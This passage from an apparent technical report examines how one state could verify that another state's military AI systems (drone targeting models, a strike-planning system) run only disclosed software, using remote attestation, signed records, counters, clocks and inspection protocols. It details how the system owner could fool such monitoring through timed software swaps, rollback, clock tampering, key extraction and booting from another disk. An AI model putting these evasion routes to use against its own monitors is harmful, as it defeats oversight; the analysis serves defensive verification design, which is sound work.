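*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) uses an idea of Leslie Lamport's to prove, with little computation, that such a request is genuine. B would pick a secret value, apply the hash function to it many times and install the final result in the device. On its first visit, B would reveal the second-to-last value, which the device would hash once and compare with the installed one. On each later visit, B would reveal the value before that. Nobody can compute an earlier value from a later one. A device that has missed three visits can still check the next value by hashing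 it three more times.

### What the prototypes achieved

Carpent and colleagues built ERASMUS on two laboratory devices. One used an 8 MHz microcontroller, the kind of chip found in a simple sensor, and took 7 seconds to measure 10 kB of memory. The other was a 1 GHz board running seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that it keeps programs apart. It measured 10 MB in 285.6 milliseconds and prepared and sent its stored records in 0.015 milliseconds. The microcontroller needed 13% more registers and 14% more logic than an unmodified chip, the same increase that on-demand attestation requires. These figures don't measure resistance to attack.

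Measurement time grows in proportion to the memory, so a drone with a processor like the 1 GHz board's would need almost two minutes to fingerprint a 4 GB AI model. A current chip would be faster, but a drone can't stop steering for even a few seconds. In *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement*, an extended version of the same work, Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2018) let the device interrupt a measurement and repeat it later. Because malware could then interrupt every measurement, they suggest that the verifier accept at most *w* missing records in a row.

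In *SeED* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni, 2017), a related protocol, the device starts the attestation itself. The paper notes that the verifier then depends on a possibly malicious device to begin. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) calls such schemes non-interactive and gives a secure clock as a typical trigger. *DB-PAISA* (2024) describes a version in which the device also compares its software with a fingerprint it already holds and reports whether the two match, so the verifier doesn't need to keep a list of expected fingerprints. B should refuse this version, because A's equipment would send it a verdict instead of a fingerprint that B could compare with its own reference value.

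### How much there is to store

In ERASMUS, states A and B would share the key *K*, so B could forge a record that incriminates A, and neither could prove to a third party who made it. A should insist on a digital signature instead, which Carpent and colleagues say could replace the message authentication code but would take more computation.

*LIRA-V* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and Jaloyan, 2021) shows that small chips can attest to each other. Two 320 MHz microcontrollers using Ed25519, a common signature scheme, completed the exchange in about 11 seconds when each measured 64 kB of memory and 31 seconds when each measured 256 kB.

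An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long. With 8 bytes for the time and 32 for the fingerprint, a record takes 104 bytes. The table shows 90 days of hourly records, 2,160 in all, signed with Ed25519 and with the smallest versions of three signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. The signature sizes for those three schemes come from D'Onghia and Lioy. The last column assumes a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second.

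| Signature | Bytes per signature | Bytes per record | 90 days | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 | 104 | 225 kB | 3 minutes |
| FN-DSA | 666 | 706 | 1.5 MB | 21 minutes |
| ML-DSA | 2,420 | 2,460 | 5.3 MB | 74 minutes |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856 | 7,896 | 17 MB | 4 hours |

Any of these fits on the cheapest memory card, so the choice of signature hardly matters when an inspector collects a disk, but it does matter when a drone has to send its records by radio.

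### Changes between two measurements

Suppose the planning system measures itself every hour on the hour. At 10:01 A's technicians load a program that proposes strikes without the agreed limits, and at 10:55 they restore the disclosed one. The records for 10:00 and 11:00 both show the disclosed program. A can repeat this every hour for 90 days, and B will collect 2,160 records with no sign of the swap.

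If measurements come at random moments, averaging one an hour, A can no longer be sure that a short change will go unmeasured. The chance that no measurement falls within a change lasting *d* hours is e^(−*d*). The 54-minute change has a 41% chance of being missed, and the chance that ten such changes are all missed is about 0.01%. A three-hour change has about a 5% chance of being missed, whereas a fixed hourly schedule would always catch it. B therefore gives up some certainty about long changes for a chance of catching short ones. Setting a maximum gap of, say, two hours would restore certainty for changes longer than that.

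Carpent and colleagues propose that the device draw each interval between measurements from a random-number generator seeded with *K*, within a lower and an upper limit, and hide the timer from all other software. The lower limit needs care because, if the device never measures itself twice within 20 minutes, A can change the software right after a measurement and undo the change 19 minutes later without any measurement recording it.

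Irregular timing also weakens the argument for unprotected storage, because B can't notice a missing record if it doesn't know when the record was due. With a shared *K*, B can recompute the schedule. If the device uses signatures instead, B needs a separate way to check the schedule or to count the records.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) shows that measuring often enough to catch every change soon takes too much processor time. TOCTOU, short for time of check to time of use, here means the time before a measurement or between two measurements, about which the verifier learns nothing. If the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to arrive, act and erase itself, the pause between measurements must be shorter than that. Measuring just 4 kB on a small chip takes 3.6 million cycles, which leaves at most 1 / (1 + 3.6), or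 about 22%, of the processor's time for the device's real work. Random intervals don't avoid this if the verifier wants near certainty of catching the malware.

RATA records changes as they happen. A small circuit monitors the processor's memory signals. Whenever anything writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time in a location that no software can write to, and the device includes that time in its evidence. Installing a program and restoring the old one both count as writes, so an attacker can't hide a change by reversing it quickly. The verifier compares the stored time with the date of the last authorised update. The circuit added about 1.4% to the chip's logic.

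For devices without a reliable clock, RATA stores a challenge from the verifier instead of the time. At each check, the device replaces the stored challenge with the new one if the program has changed since the previous check. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that the verifier keeps track of time by remembering when it issued each challenge. After a 90-day interval, B would learn whether the program had changed since its last visit, but not on which day. This version fails if B ever reuses a challenge or the device accepts one from somebody else.

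RATA would need adapting before it suited A's drones. It monitors program memory but not data memory, and the processor treats a neural network's weights as data. The prototype was a microcontroller with 64 kB of addressable memory, far simpler than a computer that interprets camera images. The circuit also updates the stored time at every restart, because somebody could have rewritten the memory by cable while the device was down. A drone that restarts before each flight would therefore always report a recent change, so B would still need a full fingerprint at every start.

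In a fleet, A could also hide undisclosed software by moving it from drone to drone, keeping it off whichever one was about to measure itself. Frolikov and colleagues address this by having all devices measure themselves at almost the same moment. Carpent and colleagues instead recommend staggering the measurements in fleets that must stay available, so that only a few devices are busy at once.

RATA's stored times can avoid the conflict. If the software on three drones last changed on 2, 5 and 9 March and all three pass a check on 1 June, they all had the correct software from 9 March to 1 June, whatever their schedules.

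### When the owner is the attacker

All of this work assumes that the attacker controls the software but does not tamper with the hardware. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon assume an attacker who can reprogram the device by cable, but cannot alter or disturb its circuits or read out their secrets. Frolikov and colleagues and Shepherd and colleagues also exclude physical attacks. A has physical access to the device, so each assumption behind ERASMUS needs checking.

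| ERASMUS relies on | Why it holds against malware | What A can do as owner |
|---|---|---|
| A secret key | Other software can't read it | Open the chip and try to extract it |
| An honest clock | No software can set it | Stop it, slow it or replace it |
| Continuous power | The owner wants the device to run | Switch it off at any time |
| Missing records as proof of guilt | Malware can't explain them | Blame a repair or a flat battery |
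| A hidden timer | Software can't read it | Watch the chip's power use for signs that a measurement has begun |
| A complete measurement | Malware has to run from the measured memory | Add a second computer or switch memory chips |
| Collection before the ring is full | The verifier comes when it likes | Delay the visit until new records overwrite old ones |

Good hardware may still protect the key and the clock, depending on who made the chip and who installed the key. Better chips don't solve problems with power, excuses or access to the building. To deal with those, B needs records that show when something is missing, and it must decide in advance how to treat a gap.

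### Linking the records

The simplest improvement is to put the fingerprint of the previous record inside each new one, so that the records form a chain. If A removes record 700, its fingerprint remains in record 701, and A can't supply another record that matches. B keeps a copy of the last record from each visit and checks that the new records continue from it.

When B collected the records, it would see a broken link wherever somebody had removed or altered one. It couldn't tell from the break alone whether A had deleted an incriminating record or the storage had failed, although a failure would be more likely to damage a whole block of neighbouring records than a single one. A second copy on separate storage would make a claim of storage failure harder to believe.

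If A deletes the newest 20 records in a chain, the rest still link correctly, so the links alone can't reveal the deletion. The on-demand check solves this if the new record, made in front of B's inspector, must contain the fingerprint of the latest record the root of trust made. The root of trust must store that fingerprint itself, in memory that A can't rewrite.

### Counters that only go up

A *monotonic counter* is a number in the root of trust that the hardware can increase but never decrease. If each record includes the next number, B can count the records even when the measurements come at random times. The device should advance the counter before each measurement. Otherwise A could watch for the start of a measurement, cut the power, and leave no sign that one had begun.

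If record 812 comes directly before record 814, B knows that the device at least began measurement 813. B can't tell whether the battery ran out during the measurement or A destroyed a record that showed other software. The counter also doesn't measure time, so the device needs a clock as well to show whether consecutive records are an hour or a month apart.

### The clock

B can compare the device's clock with its own at every collection. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about two and a half minutes in 90 days, so a difference of an hour means that the clock is faulty or someone has tampered with it. If B can reach the device briefly, it can also check the clock using Birkholz and colleagues' exchange for finding a clock's error.

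A clock that agrees on the day may still have been wrong in between. Carpent and colleagues describe how malware could exploit a clock that it was able to set:

1. The malware arrives at 10:05 and is still there at 11:00, when the device records the wrong software.
2. It deletes that record, sets the clock back to 10:05 and leaves.
3. The device reaches 11:00 a second time and makes a good record.
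4. The malware returns and sets the clock to the true time.

If A deleted a record and changed the clock to hide the deletion, the stored records alone would not reveal it. In ERASMUS no software can set the clock, but A might be able to by tampering with the hardware. A protected counter would still expose the deletion, because the deleted record used up a number. The chain would too, if the root of trust had kept the deleted record's fingerprint and put it in the next record.

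### Rollback

In a *rollback*, A copies the device's entire stored state, uses the device as it likes and then restores the copy. For example, A could copy the planning system's state after record 1,000 and then run the undisclosed program for four days. The system would make 96 hourly records of the program, and restoring the copy would erase them all.

If the counter is in the root of trust, the next record is number 1,097, and B sees that 96 records are missing. If the counter was in the storage that A copied, the next record is number 1,001 and links correctly to record 1,000, so B sees only a four-day jump in the times. If A could also set the clock back and run it fast, it could fill that jump with valid records made in a few hours, and B would not detect the gap. So the counter and the fingerprint of the latest record must both be stored where a copy of the disk won't include them.

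Even with a protected counter, the missing numbers may have an innocent cause. Honest engineers will sooner or later restore a planning system from a backup after a disk failure, which is a rollback. A could reduce the doubt by exporting the records before every repair and keeping the failed disk for B to examine.

Rollback also affects the choice of signature scheme. D'Onghia and Lioy describe two hash-based schemes, XMSS and LMS, in which the signer must track which parts of its key it has used, because using a part twice weakens the protection against forgery. If A could roll back that record, it might deliberately sign twice with the same part. SLH-DSA and ML-DSA need no such record, so they are safer when the signer is the suspect.

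### Switching the device off

The simplest attack needs no technical skill. A shuts the planning system down, starts the same computer from another disk, does what it wants and then starts the planning system normally. The root of trust might not run at all while the computer is running from the other disk.

A start-up counter and a clock with its own battery make the gap visible. B would see that the system stopped after the record of 3 May at 14:00 and restarted with the disclosed software on 4 May at 09:00, but not what happened in between. Maintenance, a power cut and a night of undisclosed planning all leave the same 19 hours without records. RATA's stored time doesn't help, because it changes at every restart.

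Frolikov and colleagues describe a "heartbeat", a periodic challenge that a device must answer to show that nobody has switched it off, damaged it or taken it away. Because the heartbeat needs a connection, a better offline measure might be to give the root of trust its own battery, so that it could fingerprint the disk while the main computer was off. The fingerprints would reveal a change left on the disk, but they would miss software started from a different disk, because the measured disk would be untouched.

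When A is the suspect, it can deliberately use up the limit of *w* missing records that Carpent and colleagues suggest. If measurements are hourly and B accepts up to three missing in a row, A can leave almost four hours between one good record and the next, and can do this every day. B would also have to limit the total number of missing records, and that limit would depend on how often honest devices miss them.

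### Choosing the two intervals

*ESAU* (2026), a design for large networks of small devices, notes that earlier attestation studies give no practical standard for *T_M*, and settles on 30 minutes to an hour. Keylime, a widely known attestation program, defaults to 2 seconds, which *ESAU* considers hard to achieve in a large network with delays. Both figures are for connected devices that are being protected from intruders.

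B could choose how often to measure A's systems by estimating how long undisclosed software would have to run to be useful. If a 30-minute planning session is enough, random measurements averaging one an hour would miss it 61% of the time, and measurements averaging one every ten minutes would miss it 5% of the time. The higher rate produces 12,960 records in 90 days, which take up 32 MB with ML-DSA signatures.

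The drone is a harder case. Measurements averaging one an hour would miss a 40-minute flight entirely 51% of the time. Averaging one every five minutes would cut that to about 0.03%, but fingerprinting a 4 GB model that often, at the speed of the 1 GHz board, would take more than a quarter of the processor's time. The drone could instead fingerprint the full model before take-off and only the smaller control program in flight, while a RATA-style circuit records any write to the model. A would have to build that circuit into the drone's main computer, and B would have to trust it.

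*T_C* depends mostly on how often A will admit inspectors, but the size of the ring is a separate decision, and B should ask for a large one. A 90-day ring gives A a reason to postpone a visit, because each day of delay erases a day of evidence. A year of hourly records with ML-DSA signatures takes less than 22 MB, so B can require a ring that covers a longer period than any delay it would tolerate.

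## Signing keys and hardware when the owner may cheat

If A copies the signing key out of a drone's root of trust, it can forge a year of flawless hourly records on a laptop. The counter, the chain of fingerprints and the clock don't prevent this, because the laptop can imitate them and sign the result with a key that B has approved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting a chip's private key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Reports about software depend on the key in the same way.

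The safest approach is for the chip to generate the signing key itself and release only the matching public key, because then no other copy has to exist. That works only if the maker built the chip as it claims. A maker that weakened the chip's random-number generator might be able to work out every key the chip produces.

### Who makes the device and who installs the key

The table leaves out one fear that B has in every case, which is that A will open the finished device later.

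| Who makes the device | What B fears | What A fears |
|---|---|---|
| A or its contractor | A kept copies of the keys, or the device signs any fingerprint on a hidden command | Very little |
| B or its contractor | Very little | A hidden transmitter or off switch inside a weapon, or records that B forged to incriminate A |
| Both jointly | A flaw that A's engineers planted and B's engineers missed | A flaw that B's engineers planted and A's engineers missed |
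| A company in A's country | A's government orders the company to hand over keys or vouch for a false one | Very little |
| A company in B's country | Very little | B's government orders the company to add a hidden function or forge records |
| A company in a third country | A has bribed or infiltrated the company | B has bribed or infiltrated the company |

In most safeguards inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspecting party designs and builds the equipment, and the host can then examine it (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, 2012). The host builds some systems that measure warheads, and the inspectors often have very little opportunity to check them. Under New START, a side that brought its own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead, and the host stored it between inspections. The host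 could also partly dismantle the equipment in an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, which may be long enough to check a simple radiation detector but not a modern chip.

A commercial chip seems to avoid the choice between A and B, but both must then trust its manufacturer, which usually acts as endorser. The best commercial option is a third-country company that neither A nor B controls, if they can find one. A signing chip doesn't need the newest technology, so they would have more companies to choose from than for an AI processor.

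*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper about data centres with thousands of AI chips, compares security features built into the main processor with separate devices attached to it. Built-in features give the clearest view of what the processor is doing, but chip companies often trade security for speed, and repairing a hardware flaw can mean replacing the processor. A and B could keep a separate device simple, publish its design and agree on a supplier. Baker and colleagues expect both approaches to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

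The factory that makes the device doesn't have to install its signing key. If it does, it can keep a copy. A and B could instead have each unit generate its own key after delivery. People from both sides would watch, each write down the public key, and then seal the unit.

Baker and colleagues also warn that a chip's designer can usually sign updates to its internal software. If A's contractor kept that authority, it could send an update that made the unit sign anything. A and B should therefore revoke the designer's update key during installation, and either forbid updates or require both sides' signatures for each one. Both also have reason to check the unit's software during installation. Tolk and Rembold, in *Verification of Operating Software for Cooperative Monitoring Applications*, observe that a monitoring agency has to know that nobody altered its software to give misleading results,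 and that the host may want to verify the software too. Each side could compile the agreed source code itself, and the two could compare fingerprints of the compiled software before anyone loads it.

### Months in the owner's hands

People with physical access to attestation hardware have repeatedly defeated it, some on small budgets. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of protected processing environments, noted that no design at the time defended against an attacker who physically breaks into the chip. A has the device for months at a time, with a state's laboratories and nobody watching. B should therefore assume that A may be able to extract a key, and design the arrangement to limit what A gains by it and to make the attempt visible.

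If every device has its own key, opening one chip lets A fake evidence for only one drone. But whoever has the key can also sign records with past dates. If B collects records every 90 days and A extracts the key on day 80, A can rewrite the records for all 80 days. It can't rewrite earlier periods, because B already has those records. Whether B can believe the records for the whole interval therefore depends on the unit's condition at collection, and broken seals on day 90 cast doubt even on the records from day 1.

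B could take the old unit home at every visit and leave a new one with a new key. A would then never have a unit for longer than the time between two visits, and B's laboratory could look for signs that A had opened it without time pressure. A would have to be sure that the old unit contains only fingerprints, times and its own key. If A could extract a key without leaving any mark, neither B's laboratory nor any later check of the signatures would reveal it.

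### Choosing units at random

Each side wants to be the last to inspect a unit in private before it goes into use. A wants to check that B hasn't hidden a transmitter in it, and B wants to check that A hasn't rigged it. Whoever inspects it last could also alter it, so neither will let the other go last.

MacArthur and colleagues, who work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, propose a way out. Adapted to signing units, with invented numbers, it would go like this:

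1. Engineers from A and B design the unit together, and each side keeps an identical reference copy.
2. A manufactures ten units and examines all of them privately.
3. B picks one unit at random to install and three to take home. Both sides seal the other six as spares.
4. B's laboratory takes its three units apart and compares them with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the chosen unit on site, have it generate its key and install it.

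A has examined every unit, so it can accept whichever one B picks. B cannot open the installed unit, but A had to make the units without knowing which ones B would open. If A rigs one of the ten units, there is a 10% chance that B installs it and a 30% chance that B opens it. A does best by rigging two, which gives a 13% chance that B installs a rigged unit and opens only good ones, and a 53% chance that B opens at least one rigged unit. If A rigs all ten, B is certain to open a rigged one.

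B is less likely to catch rigged units in a fleet because it installs many more units than it opens. Suppose A makes 210 units for its 200 drones and B opens ten. If A has rigged 20 of the 210, B has a 36% chance of missing all of them. B can open more, but each one takes money and laboratory time.

The argument also assumes that B would recognise a rigged unit when it opened one. Baker and colleagues describe checking whether the finished chip matches the layout its maker claims, and whether that layout matches the claimed circuit with nothing added. The chip industry already takes chips apart layer by layer to investigate failures and patent disputes. Advanced chips can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest examining only the part that holds the security functions. The examination should include the first program in the chip's permanent memory, because that program reports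 on itself and could hide changes to itself.

B has to keep the chosen unit under seal or in sight until installation, because otherwise A could swap it and make the random draw pointless. MacArthur and colleagues admit that people often invoke random selection without understanding its practicalities well, and that it can become cumbersome and expensive. They also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, and do not cover the case where one is not. The selection odds hold even if A is dishonest, but joint design and custody inside A's buildings need considerable cooperation.

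### Two signing units that must agree

A and B could also each contribute their own unit. Each unit would read the drone's software, compute its fingerprint and sign the result with its own key. A record would count only if both signatures were valid and the fingerprints matched.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in 1988, describes linking two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge the data undetectably unless all the parties conspire, no data have to be kept secret from any of them, and an outside arbiter can be convinced that the data are authentic. This would also remove the shared-key weakness in ERASMUS.

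The Sandia result assumes that a trustworthy system for gathering the data already exists, and covers only what happens to the data afterwards. If both units received their fingerprints from A's main computer, both would sign whatever it sent them, so each unit has to read the software for itself. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, by nacicankaya and four colleagues, describes a design that uses passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without processing it, so that a processor trusted by each side can watch the same traffic. The design came out of a research challenge and is meant for AI hardware that exchanges data over a network. Something similar might work inside A's planning system, but it would be harder to do on a drone's circuit board.

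The pair protects B less than A, because A has custody of both units. B can't frame A, because it never has the key in A's unit, but A can get the key in B's unit if it can open the chip. B does gain certainty that nobody rigged its unit at the factory, so A has to physically break into it after delivery, and B can look for the damage.

If the two fingerprints differ, the mismatch alone can't show whether A cheated, B built its unit to raise a false alarm, or one unit failed. Either side can also cut off the evidence by letting its unit stop reporting. A and B would have to agree beforehand that a mismatch leads to an inspection rather than an accusation.

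A would still have B's electronics inside its own system. A could shield B's unit and make it communicate only through A's unit, which would pass on messages of a fixed length, but B's unit might still hide information in its signatures. A might accept this in a planning room, but it is much less likely to accept a rival's chip in a weapon it flies into combat.

### Checking certificates without the maker's servers

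With a commercial chip, B relies on *certificates*, signed statements that a public key belongs to a genuine device. One certificate covers the chip's key, and others link it to the maker's root key, which B has to trust from the start. The maker also publishes a *revocation list* of certificates it has withdrawn. Checking programs normally download the certificates and the list from the maker's servers.

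AMD's SEV-SNP is a feature of its current EPYC server processors that runs software in protected memory and signs a report of what the processor loaded. The offline procedure in Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* replaces the downloads with hand-carried files:

1. On the air-gapped server, an operator generates a file that identifies the exact certificates the server needs.
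2. On a connected computer, the operator uses that file to download the certificates from AMD.
3. The operator installs them on the air-gapped server, which from then on sends them along with every report.
4. The operator downloads the revocation list for that generation of processor and loads it by hand into the program that checks the reports.

Anjuna's checking program rejects a revocation list that lacks AMD's signature, is older than the one it already has, or has passed the date by which AMD was due to issue the next one. Rejecting older lists stops an attacker from reusing one issued before a key was revoked. By default, the program also expires a stored list after 24 hours, but an offline operator can turn this limit off and rely on AMD's date. If the program has no current list, every check fails, though an emergency override can suspend revocation checking.

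Neither setting works well with a list that is months old. The strict rule rejects honest devices along with the others, and suspending checks lets through a key that AMD revoked last month. The problem is smaller between A and B, because the list never has to enter A's network. B can check the reports on its own computer at home, or its inspectors can bring a laptop with a list that is a few days old.

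Steps 1 to 3 affect A because requesting certificates shows AMD which chips somebody is preparing to use. A could request certificates for many chips at once, before deciding where to install them.

Late revocation is harder to deal with. Suppose B collects records in June and finds that the maker revoked the chip's key in May. Records dated April may be forged, because whoever had the key could have signed them in May. B should put aside everything that key has signed since the last collection. The maker can only revoke keys that it knows are compromised, so if A extracts a key from its own drone and tells nobody, the key will never appear on the revocation list.

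For a small fleet, A and B could do without the maker's certificates and use the public keys that both sides wrote down at installation as the register. An Ed25519 public key is 32 bytes, so 200 keys take up 6.4 kB, or a few printed pages. At each visit, the two sides would cross out the keys of lost, repaired or suspect units.

B also has to protect its own computer. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs for checking evidence read files that an attacker may have written, and that a fault in such a program can compromise the whole verifier. Its design runs the checking code for each type of device in isolation and includes that code's fingerprint in the result. The device can supply the checking code or its location. B should accept such code from A only after reading it and compiling it itself.

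### Evidence about the measuring software

A signed report from A's planning system can mislead even if the key is safe and the signature is genuine. The measuring tool reads the disk through the operating system. If A has altered the operating system, it can give the tool the disclosed program while running a different one. The unaltered tool then computes the correct fingerprint of the disclosed program, and the system reports it.

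In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) describe reports that cover only a few components as shallow. They built a system that reports more fully on a computer that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one, using four programs to receive, rewrite, filter and export each message. Its evidence covers the start-up sequence, the core of the operating system, the security rules that separate the programs, and the programs and their settings.

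Thomas and colleagues' rule is to measure each layer before anything that depends on it. If the device measures the planning program before the operating system, A can use an altered operating system to fake the first result, then repair the operating system before the device measures it. If the device measures the operating system first, A has to alter it in the short time between the two measurements.

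Thomas and colleagues also lock the signing key inside a security chip that will use it only if the recorded start-up sequence matches the approved one. A valid signature therefore identifies the device and shows that the computer started with the approved operating system and security rules, which let only the approved measuring software request a signature. In tests, they changed each start-up component in turn, and each time the signing key became unavailable. A complete check took about 5.5 seconds on average, and running one every 15 seconds reduced the number of emails processed by 1.3%. They used a software imitation of the security chip, so the tests did not measure how well a real chip would resist an attacker.

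The design still has a circular dependency, because the tool that checks the operating system relies on that same operating system for its information and protection. Thomas and colleagues analysed the design formally and found no successful attack, but only after they excluded attackers who study the measuring tools and tailor their tampering to them. They propose, but have not built, a version that isolates the tool so that it can read the operating system's memory directly and the operating system can't alter the tool.

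They also assume that the attacker can't change the hardware or its built-in start-up code, and can't alter the system at the exact moment a check begins. A can do the first and may manage the second, because it knows when B's inspectors are coming. Layering still helps B, because B then has to trust without evidence only the signing unit, the start-up code and the connections between them, rather than the whole computer. B can also examine those parts by random selection. Baker and colleagues warn that even a genuine root of trust could be a decoy that isn't connected to the rest of the chip, so B has to check the unit's wiring as well as the unit itself.

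Baker and colleagues suggest adding a hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle in which the computer runs without approved start-up code. This would also help when A starts the computer from another disk. On a 1 GHz processor, an hour of undisclosed planning would add 3.6 trillion to the count. B would learn how long the unapproved software had run, but not what it had done.

Tying the key to the start-up sequence makes maintenance harder, because each operating system update changes the approved values and, under the basic scheme, the device then needs a new key. If A updates its planning system every month and B visits every three months, A has to delay security updates or lose the evidence. The security chip can instead accept new values that a separate approval key has signed. Whoever holds the approval key decides what counts as an approved start-up, so B should insist that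 every change carry both sides' signatures.

### Anti-tamper protection and inspection

A will want a drone to erase its secrets if an enemy captures and opens it. Scher and Thiergart describe a comparable idea for AI chips, a secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. But B wants to open a drone's signing unit and find everything intact.

Protection that works against an enemy also works against B's inspectors, who would open a unit and find a blank chip. A could blame the blank chip on an oversensitive case or a hard landing. A will also want to keep the protective circuits secret, which conflicts with MacArthur and colleagues' rule that neither side may put a "black box" into the equipment, meaning any part the other side doesn't fully understand. If A has a code that switches the protection off for maintenance, A can open the unit whenever it likes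 without triggering it.

Some of the conflict goes away if A keeps its secrets out of the signing unit. MacArthur and colleagues recommend that equipment store no classified information when it is switched off. A signing unit could meet that rule if it contained only fingerprints, times and its own key, and an enemy who captured it would learn little. Both sides would then want the unit to erase its key when somebody opens the case, because A doesn't want a captured unit to sign anything and B wants to know that somebody opened it. B can examine working units if it opens its random sample before anyone switches on this protection. Both sides then switch it on together in the remaining units.

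Publishing the unit's design would help an enemy who captures one, but it would also attract outside experts to test it. An interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does "90%" of its attack tests on open-source systems because they are much easier to study. For a unit without military secrets, A probably gains more from that scrutiny than it loses by publishing.

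The drone's main computer is harder to check. It contains the targeting model, which A has shown to B but not to its other enemies, so A will keep the computer in a protected case. The signing unit has to read the model through that case, and B can't check the connection without opening the case. A could let B choose a few drones at random. A would then erase their secrets, open them so that inspectors can trace the wiring, and reload the software before the drones return to service. The inspection would show how those drones were wired on that day, and B would still have to seal the cases of the rest.

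The planning system has less of this problem because it stays in a guarded headquarters, where capture is unlikely. A could therefore do without a self-erasing case around the main computer and let inspectors look at the wiring on every visit.

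## Getting evidence out of an air-gapped system

Commercial AI models already run on networks like the one that holds A's planning system. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes two American networks, SIPRNet for classified information and JWICS for top-secret material, as isolated from the outside. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, announced that eight companies would supply AI for its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

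Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the approvals cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts. Outsiders know little about what the models do on these networks. In July the US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the department whether AI helps to select targets and how the department checks the results. She also complained that it had published virtually no contract details.

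The models also change quickly. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk. By September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the official in charge (quoted in Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Maven, which the forces use in operations, had switched months earlier, and its users now work with ChatGPT and Grok. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, and the department has since stopped using all Anthropic products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

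If A's planning system changed as fast, B's reference values from spring would be out of date by autumn. A would have to disclose each new model, and the company that owns it might object to giving a rival state a copy. Michael also wants several models available at once, because the best one may change every month. With such a system, B would need a reference value for each model and a record of which one produced each proposal.

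A can get evidence about this software to B in four ways. Letting B's inspectors read the records on site and take away only a yes or no reveals least about A. A can also keep the records and give B fingerprints of them, send the records out on disks, or send them through a one-way link. Disks and the link release the same records, but the link delivers them much sooner.

### A yes or no from the inspection room

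The most secretive arrangement keeps every record inside A's headquarters:

1. B's inspector rolls dice to produce a challenge, and A's operator types it into the planning system.
2. The system measures itself and makes a new record that includes the challenge.
3. A's operator copies all the records since the last visit onto a disk and loads them into a checking computer that has no network connection.
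4. The checking computer verifies the signatures, the chain and the counters, and compares the fingerprints with B's reference values.
5. The inspector goes home with one word. The disk and the checking computer stay behind.

A hundred rolls of an ordinary die give slightly more randomness than a 32-byte challenge needs. A's officers can watch the rolls, so they know that the challenge contains no instructions written in B's laboratories. The newest record is seconds old when the inspector sees the result, and B gets no newer information until the next visit.

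The weak point is the checking computer, because neither side can trust one that the other supplied. B could bring four identical laptops and let A choose one for the check, which takes place in a shielded room. A could take all four apart afterwards. Before the inspector leaves, A needs to read any written notes and make sure the answer is one word, because a list of which computers passed would show B how many A has and which ones are out of order.

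B gives up the chance to re-examine the evidence if it later learns that someone had stolen a signing key or that its own checking program had a fault. It also can't show the evidence to its allies or to a sceptical parliament.

### Fingerprints out, records at home

A *deposit* lets B check later that A hasn't changed its records, while A keeps them. At the end of each month, A computes one fingerprint from all of that month's records, prints it as 64 characters and hands it to B's embassy. The records stay in A's safe until the next inspection, when A produces them and B computes the fingerprint again. If A has changed even a single bit, the two fingerprints won't match.

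A deposit proves that the records existed on the day B received it, but A could have prepared them long before. B can set an earliest possible date with the periodic marker described earlier. If every July record contains a number that B announced on 1 July, and B receives the deposit on 1 August, A must have made the records between those dates. Weekly markers and deposits would narrow the interval to a week.

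A must make exactly one deposit per period. Otherwise it could deposit the true records and a cleaned-up set, and later open whichever one suited it.

A can open a few of a month's records and keep the rest closed. It joins the records' fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains, which it deposits. This forms a tree, which has ten levels for July's 744 hourly records. To prove that the record for 14 July at 03:00 belongs to the deposit, A shows that record and ten other fingerprints, which total 320 bytes. B can choose at random which hours A opens.

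The deposit itself can give things away. Suppose A has planning systems at a northern and a southern headquarters, and each month it deposits the bare fingerprint of the software at each. Identical files always have identical fingerprints, so B learns three things without opening any record:

- If the northern fingerprint is the same from March to July and different in August, A changed the software there in August.
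- If the two fingerprints match, both headquarters run the same version. If the northern one changes first, A may be trying out something new there.
- If B has a copy of a program that A might be using, such as an AI model that anyone can download, it can compute that program's fingerprint and look for a match.

Adding the time to the file doesn't help, because B knows the schedule and can compute the result for every likely version at every hour. What does help is a secret random value, the same remedy that protects short settings from guessing. A deposits

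*C* = *H*(*r*, *F*),

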